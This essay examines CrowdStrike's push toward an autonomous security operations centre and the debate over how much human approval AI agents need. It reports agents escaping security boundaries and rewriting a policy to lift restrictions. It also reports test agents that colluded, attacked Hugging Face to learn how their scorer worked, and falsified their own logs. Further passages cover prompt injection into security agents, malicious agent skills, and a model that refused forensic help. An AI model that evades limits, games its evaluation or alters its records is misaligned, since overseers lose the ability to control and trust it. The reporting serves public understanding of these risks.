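Gartner, another research firm, had rejected the goal itself before Kurtz spoke, subtitling its *Predict 2025* report "There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC". Gartner analyst Pete Shoard argued in The Nation's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025) that complete automation would require flawless accuracy, which nobody can achieve, and that by the time a team has automated one task, ten new problems will have appeared.

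The accuracy argument sets too high a standard. Human analysts are slow and make mistakes too, so a fallible system could still be the better choice if its errors did less harm than theirs. Shoard's argument about new problems is better, but it applies best to automation that somebody must build one task at a time, whereas agents can attempt a task that nobody has automated.

Forrester's 2022 essay is also partly out of date. Forrester argued that security tools must follow rules, that attackers enjoy breaking those rules, and that technology lacks human ingenuity. The points about rules and ingenuity are weaker now because language models are not bound by a fixed list of rules in this sense. Forrester is still right that attackers will study whatever defends a network and may attack the defence itself. If an agent made the same mistake every time, attackers could reliably use it to get in.

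Gartner's published views also differ. Two days after the keynote, Gartner (2025) forecast that a secure digital world would depend on an "Autonomous Cyber Immune System", and argued for preventing attacks over detecting and responding to them. Its analysts do seem to agree that buyers should ask for proof. According to Computer Weekly, Gartner expects 70% of large SOCs to try AI agents by 2028, but only 15% to achieve measurable improvements without structured evaluation. Gartner analyst Craig Lawson advised buyers to ask vendors for results from "environments like your own".

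### "Moving up, not out"

In his post, Kurtz assured analysts that they were "moving up, not out". Four months earlier, he had told his staff that about 500 of them, or 5% of the workforce, would lose their jobs.

In the memo, dated 6 May and included in CrowdStrike's *Form 8-K* (2025), Kurtz explained the cuts as a change in how the company operated. He listed AI first among three reasons, ahead of market demand and the expansion of sales and customer support. He wrote that AI "flattens our hiring curve" and makes the whole company more efficient. He did not write that AI had taken over the 500 jobs, or that any of them belonged to security analysts. He said CrowdStrike would keep hiring, mainly engineers and people who work with customers.

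Neil MacDonald of Gartner pointed out in CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike cuts 5% of workforce after revenue jumped 29% last year* (2025) that a flatter hiring curve means recruiting fewer people, not dismissing existing staff. He warned that AI could serve as an excuse for an underperforming part of the business. Jeff Pollard of Forrester thought there had probably been some real efficiency gains, but said "AI-washing" was now common in such announcements. Zeus Kerravala of ZK Research took the memo more at face value and expected further cuts. The layoffs are thus poor evidence that agents replace analysts. Kurtz was, however, willing to link AI to a smaller workforce when he addressed investors and employees, a link he left out when he addressed customers' analysts.

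Those analysts have reason to ask what "up" means. Forrester saw an "unspoken truth" at the conference, which was that SOCs would need fewer people, especially in tier-1 jobs. It expected more competition for experienced staff and an "experience chasm" between them and beginners. Whether total employment falls depends on how much work there is. If agents take over half the work and the number of attacks doubles, a SOC needs as many people as before, though perhaps not the same ones.

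Sentonas gave a more cautious answer than Kurtz. He told Computer Weekly that the agentic SOC was not about cutting staff and that people would concentrate on the most complex 1–2% of attacks. But he limited this claim to the technology "today", and he warned that without tier-1 jobs nobody would gain the experience to become a senior analyst.

In *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, the Gartner analysts D'Hoinne and Shoard predict that by 2028 a third of senior security operations jobs will stay empty for more than a year, because fewer juniors will have had the chance to learn. They do not show how they reached this figure. They recommend training juniors faster, paying them to stay, and having staff regularly verify cases by hand. The manual checks would use up some of the hours that automation saves, but they would also help catch attacks in cases that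 agents had wrongly closed.

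## Rogue agents and the case for more autonomy, 2026

As companies gave AI agents more routine work, Kurtz saw controlling those agents as another market for CrowdStrike. VentureBeat's *CrowdStrike bets on agentic workforces to outpace AI driven adversaries* reports that he said at Fal.Con 2025 that agents "look a lot like a human", with an identity, work to do and access to data, and that some companies even give them employee IDs. In 2026 he warned more strongly about what agents might do, while arguing that CrowdStrike's own agents should act with less human approval.

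### Kurtz's warnings

On the day of Kurtz's 2025 keynote, CrowdStrike announced a deal to buy Pangea, a start-up that makes guardrails for AI. The purchase supported a new product line, called AI detection and response (AIDR), that watches and restrains the AI agents a company uses. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Kurtz accepted that companies would need people and new tools to manage agents, which might number in the millions.

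He devoted a keynote to the problem on 24 March 2026, at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco. According to the official abstract, RSAC's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026), most organisations deploy agents with "less governance than they'd give an intern". On stage, Kurtz described an agent that joined a company's Slack channel and got round every security boundary. Another company gave an agent its security policy, and the agent rewrote the policy to escape the restrictions.

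SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) reports both stories but does not name the companies or describe the agents' permissions. Careless access control may explain the second story as much as the agent's cleverness does, because a company can let an agent read its security policy without letting it edit the file. Kurtz's remedy was the "AI Operational Reality Manifesto", a framework that the abstract promoted as a way to deploy AI "at maximum velocity" with the board's confidence. He wanted companies to supervise agents more closely without adopting them more slowly.

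Agents can also let attackers in. Kurtz described ClawHavoc, an attack through a public registry of add-ons, called "skills", for the AI agent OpenClaw. VentureBeat (2026) reports that in February Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about one in eight. Some of them stole passwords.

A more everyday problem for a SOC is telling agents from people. Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that an agent running someone's web browser looks "indistinguishable" from that person running it. There is now another innocent explanation for the activity on the clerk's laptop, because an AI assistant she left running could have listed the other machines on the network. CrowdStrike's sensor can check this by tracing the chain of program launches back to either the clerk's desktop or the AI application.

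### CrowdStrike's own agents

The same warnings apply to security agents. An agent that can disable accounts and disconnect machines has powers that most office agents don't need. It also routinely reads commands, files and emails written by attackers, who can hide instructions in them, hoping the agent will follow them.

CrowdStrike's answer is to restrict and monitor its own agents much as it would anyone else's. On its product page, the company promises to log every answer, limit every action to the user's permissions and screen each agent for unauthorised access. Analysts can also stop an agent mid-task, though that helps only if somebody notices a problem.

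CrowdStrike rechecks a sample of its agents' decisions to catch mistakes that nobody has noticed. Austin Murphy, who runs Falcon Complete, said his team compares these decisions with what a principal-level analyst would do, according to eSecurity Planet. The article gives no results. Customers might want someone else to check the decisions, because CrowdStrike supplies the agents, the guardrails and the sensor that records what happens.

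VentureBeat compared CrowdStrike's and Cisco's products and found that neither company had worked out how to keep human approval while responding at machine speed. It also found that no vendor offered a ready-made model of normal agent behaviour, which would make abnormal behaviour easier to spot.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

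*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents looked for ways to cheat because faults in the test had made their tasks impossible. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

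METR took no payment for the investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also had to hand much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. CrowdStrike promises to log everything, but a log is good evidence only if the agent cannot alter it.

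Kurtz built his Fal.Con keynote of 1 September around the incident. "The company was spared because of the agent's intent, not the defense," he said, according to CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026). In his account, Hugging Face's security tools detected the activity but did not raise enough alarms to page the administrators. When the company asked an AI model to help with the forensic work, the model refused because of its safety restrictions. Kurtz concluded that the attackers, but not the defenders, had frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

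The refusal is his best evidence, because if safety restrictions stop a victim from analysing an attack, there is a good case for giving vetted defenders a model that will do the analysis. But the incident is weaker evidence for removing human approval. Wijk and colleagues describe a "multi-day hack", so people would have had time to act if the alarms had reached them, and an agent that did only triage might have been enough.

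Kurtz also said that "intent stopped the attack". According to the investigators' timeline, the activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but the investigators did not know why so many had ended then. The agents' narrow goal probably limited the damage, but it may not have ended the attack.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, drew a different lesson at the same conference. According to eSecurity Planet, he said that powerful models need deterministic security controls around them, and that the model cannot be the security boundary. A deterministic control gives the same answer every time, as when a firewall blocks an outside connection regardless of why the agent attempted it. Brockman shared Kurtz's urgency, however, and in *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026) he describes a temporary "defender's window" before attackers gain the same capabilities. OpenAI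 ran the agents that carried out the attack, and CrowdStrike is building OpenAI's models into its platform, so both men had a stake in how people understood the incident.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs produce such behaviour and whether developers' fixes would work. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that other experts expect established security controls to contain most of the risk.

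These views lead to different purchases. If the main problem was that Hugging Face had weaker AI than its attackers, a stronger defensive agent is a sensible remedy. If the main problem was that capable agents ignored the limits of their task, a defensive agent could do the same, and buying one makes fixed controls more important. In this case, the problem of agents ignoring limits came first, because OpenAI's isolation failed before Hugging Face had anything to defend against.

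### SafeMind

CrowdStrike responded to the shortage of defensive AI with SafeMind, a system it developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. It has two models, Red Tempest for attack and Blue Solano for defence. They work on a "digital twin", a simulated copy of a customer's systems. Red Tempest searches the copy for a route an intruder could take, Blue Solano closes it, and Red Tempest tries again. The cycle continues until no routes remain, according to SiliconANGLE's *Breakout time hits zero as CrowdStrike unveils autonomous red teaming* (2026).

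In practice, that means no routes that Red Tempest can find. The copy also has to be accurate, because a real attacker could still find a forgotten server that the copy leaves out. But a twin lets a customer see what a fix breaks before applying it to the real network, which is an obvious attraction for CrowdStrike, whose untested update crashed 8.5 million machines. Montenegro (2026), in *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*, considered the twin the most promising part of the company's modelling work because it could give the AI knowledge of a customer's systems that is usually hard and expensive to supply.

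Kurtz told theCUBE that SafeMind was "52% better than the best frontier model" at identifying vulnerabilities and other issues, and 98% cheaper. Both figures come from CrowdStrike's own tests, and neither measures whether an agent can be trusted to respond to an attack. In SiliconANGLE's *George Kurtz says the AI control plane is CrowdStrike’s next security frontier* (2026), he does not name the rival model or say how many of the findings were false alarms. If "52% better" refers to the number found, it could mean 76 flaws where the other model found 50. The saving may matter more to customers if it holds up, because a check that costs $2 instead of $100 can run far more often.

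Kurtz presented SafeMind as a way of "giving the power back to the defender". Its capabilities are part of Falcon, but for now CrowdStrike restricts access to the models themselves through a programme called Project QuiltWorks. The restriction is reasonable, because a model that finds routes into a network would be just as useful to an intruder.

### Agents that investigate together

At Fal.Con 2026, CrowdStrike also introduced agentic SOC investigations in which an orchestrator agent calls in specialist agents that work at the same time and share what they find (CrowdStrike, 2026). In the clerk's case, one agent could examine the sign-in, another the program on her laptop, and a third her activity in cloud services. They would reach a single verdict, then either close the case or pass it to an analyst with the evidence attached.

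Sharing findings should prevent the mistakes that agents make when each sees only part of a case, but it could also spread an error. If the first agent wrongly concludes that the clerk is travelling, the others may interpret the rest of the evidence as if that were true. Tsegai and colleagues got much better results from a system in which one agent had to challenge another's verdict. CrowdStrike's announcement does not describe a similar step.

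The agents also learn from each customer's corrections and past decisions. Customers can choose which steps of each workflow run automatically and which need approval, continuing the "bounded autonomy" of 2025. The joint investigations and the new workspace for these settings were still in public preview in September.

### Falcon Guardian

CrowdStrike's main product for controlling other companies' agents is Falcon Guardian, which it launched at the same conference as its AIDR product. According to CrowdStrike (2026), the sensor finds AI agents on Windows and Mac computers, including unapproved ones, and records who deployed them. It links a user's request to the tools the agent used and the changes it made. Administrators can list the agents allowed to run, and Guardian blocks the rest. A gateway for checking AI traffic and a managed service run by Falcon Complete were still to come.

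"Governance alone can't stop an agent already in motion," Kurtz said in the press release. This is a fair argument for monitoring agents as they work, because a written policy can't disconnect an agent. But Guardian can assess an agent's action more easily than the purpose behind it.

Montenegro considers purpose the harder problem. "Authorization lives at the goal level, not the action level," he writes, and a monitoring tool cannot reconstruct an intention that nobody recorded. An accounts agent might pay a fraudulent supplier using only permitted steps. Similarly, an SOC agent told to clear the queue could do so by closing detections, each of which its permissions would allow it to close. To Montenegro's satisfaction, CrowdStrike's identity team admitted that the industry still lacks the language to explain this kind of authorisation to customers.

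### "Maybe the human has to be in the loop"

Kurtz told theCUBE that he wanted "a level of automation where the car drives itself". He accepted that "maybe the human has to be in the loop" for anything truly critical, then talked about automating "the most mundane task" at the speed of the attacker.

In 2025 Kurtz had called full autonomy "not optional" and looked forward to security systems that ran without human intervention. The new wording is softer because it allows for human approval, but only as an exception in critical cases. He still compared his goal to a self-driving car. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was more definite about the human role. According to eSecurity Planet, he expected security work to become much more autonomous over the next five years, with people still involved in the most important decisions.

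Kurtz's argument again depended on speed. He told the Fal.Con audience that breakout time "is over" and that there is "no time at all" to deal with attacks by AI agents. CrowdStrike's latest published average breakout time was still 29 minutes, down from 48 the year before, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. CRN's transcript of the keynote mistakenly gives the record as 27 minutes. As in 2025, his argument rules out human approval only for the fastest attacks.

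Some attacks by AI agents are also slower than the record. In IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO*, Sam Rubin of Unit 42, the incident-response arm of CrowdStrike's competitor Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker who used AI agents to exploit 50 vulnerabilities and attack paths in ten hours. He said people would have needed a couple of weeks. Ten hours still leaves time for a person to make some of the decisions. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike gave faster examples in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), including complete intrusions within minutes.

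Kurtz's exception creates a problem because a company's most critical systems are where a mistaken shutdown would do the most harm, but also where an intruder can do the most harm while the agent waits for approval. One solution is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. For example, a customer might let an agent disconnect the payroll server for ten minutes while it calls an analyst, but require approval before it deletes anything. The customer should probably set a different rule for payday, when even a short outage could delay wages.

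### Attackers and customers

In September, Montenegro wrote that the industry was preparing for AI-enabled attacks "that have not fully arrived". He noted that the best-known cases involved models misbehaving in tests as much as criminals using them. Krista Case of theCUBE Research also said such attacks were not yet happening at scale.

The evidence changed during the autumn. *NSA official turned founder* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a lone attacker who used AI agents to break into seven Korean lenders. In November, *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reported that Greg Davison spent a weekend taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and found that the response firms he contacted had no capacity left. By December, Kurtz was saying that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike tracks were AI-assisted, according to *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks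 CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026).

Kurtz's figure does not show how many attacks agents carried out themselves, because "AI-assisted" could also cover a criminal who used a chatbot to write one email. Still, the threat is now harder to dismiss as mostly hypothetical. Montenegro's other doubt remains, that companies may be preparing for break-ins when the greater danger is an agent misusing access it already has.

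Kaplan, who runs the security company Synack, argues that the answer for defenders "is not fewer people". But Forrester's *RSAC 2026* (2026) found that by March a shortage of open positions had replaced the old shortage of staff, which weakens Kurtz's 2023 argument that companies need AI because analysts are scarce.

CrowdStrike's next stage depends on how much control customers will give its AI defenders, according to AInauten's short news summary *CrowdStrike’s CEO says AI agents can hack like nation-states*. Customers are buying more from the company. Its net new annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions it added, was $256 million in the quarter to April and $333 million in the quarter to July. In the quarter to October it reached $419.2 million, up 58% on a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal*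 (2026).

24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributes the latest growth to customers moving more of their security onto Falcon under a flexible licence, which can include AI agents but also many unrelated products. Kurtz said that soon after the quarter ended, Falcon Guardian passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, about 1.6% of the company's total. That is a fast start for a new product, but Guardian's sales measure demand for watching agents, not for letting them run a SOC.

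Other signs of adoption are mixed. VentureBeat reported in March that 85% of the large customers Cisco surveyed were testing AI agents of some kind, but only 5% had put them into production. Forrester observed that almost every vendor of security operations tools now talks about an "agentic SOC", often meaning only that its product contains AI agents. CrowdStrike's headline results omit two figures that would better measure Kurtz's progress: how many customers let agents disconnect machines without approval, and how often analysts later had to reverse those decisions.
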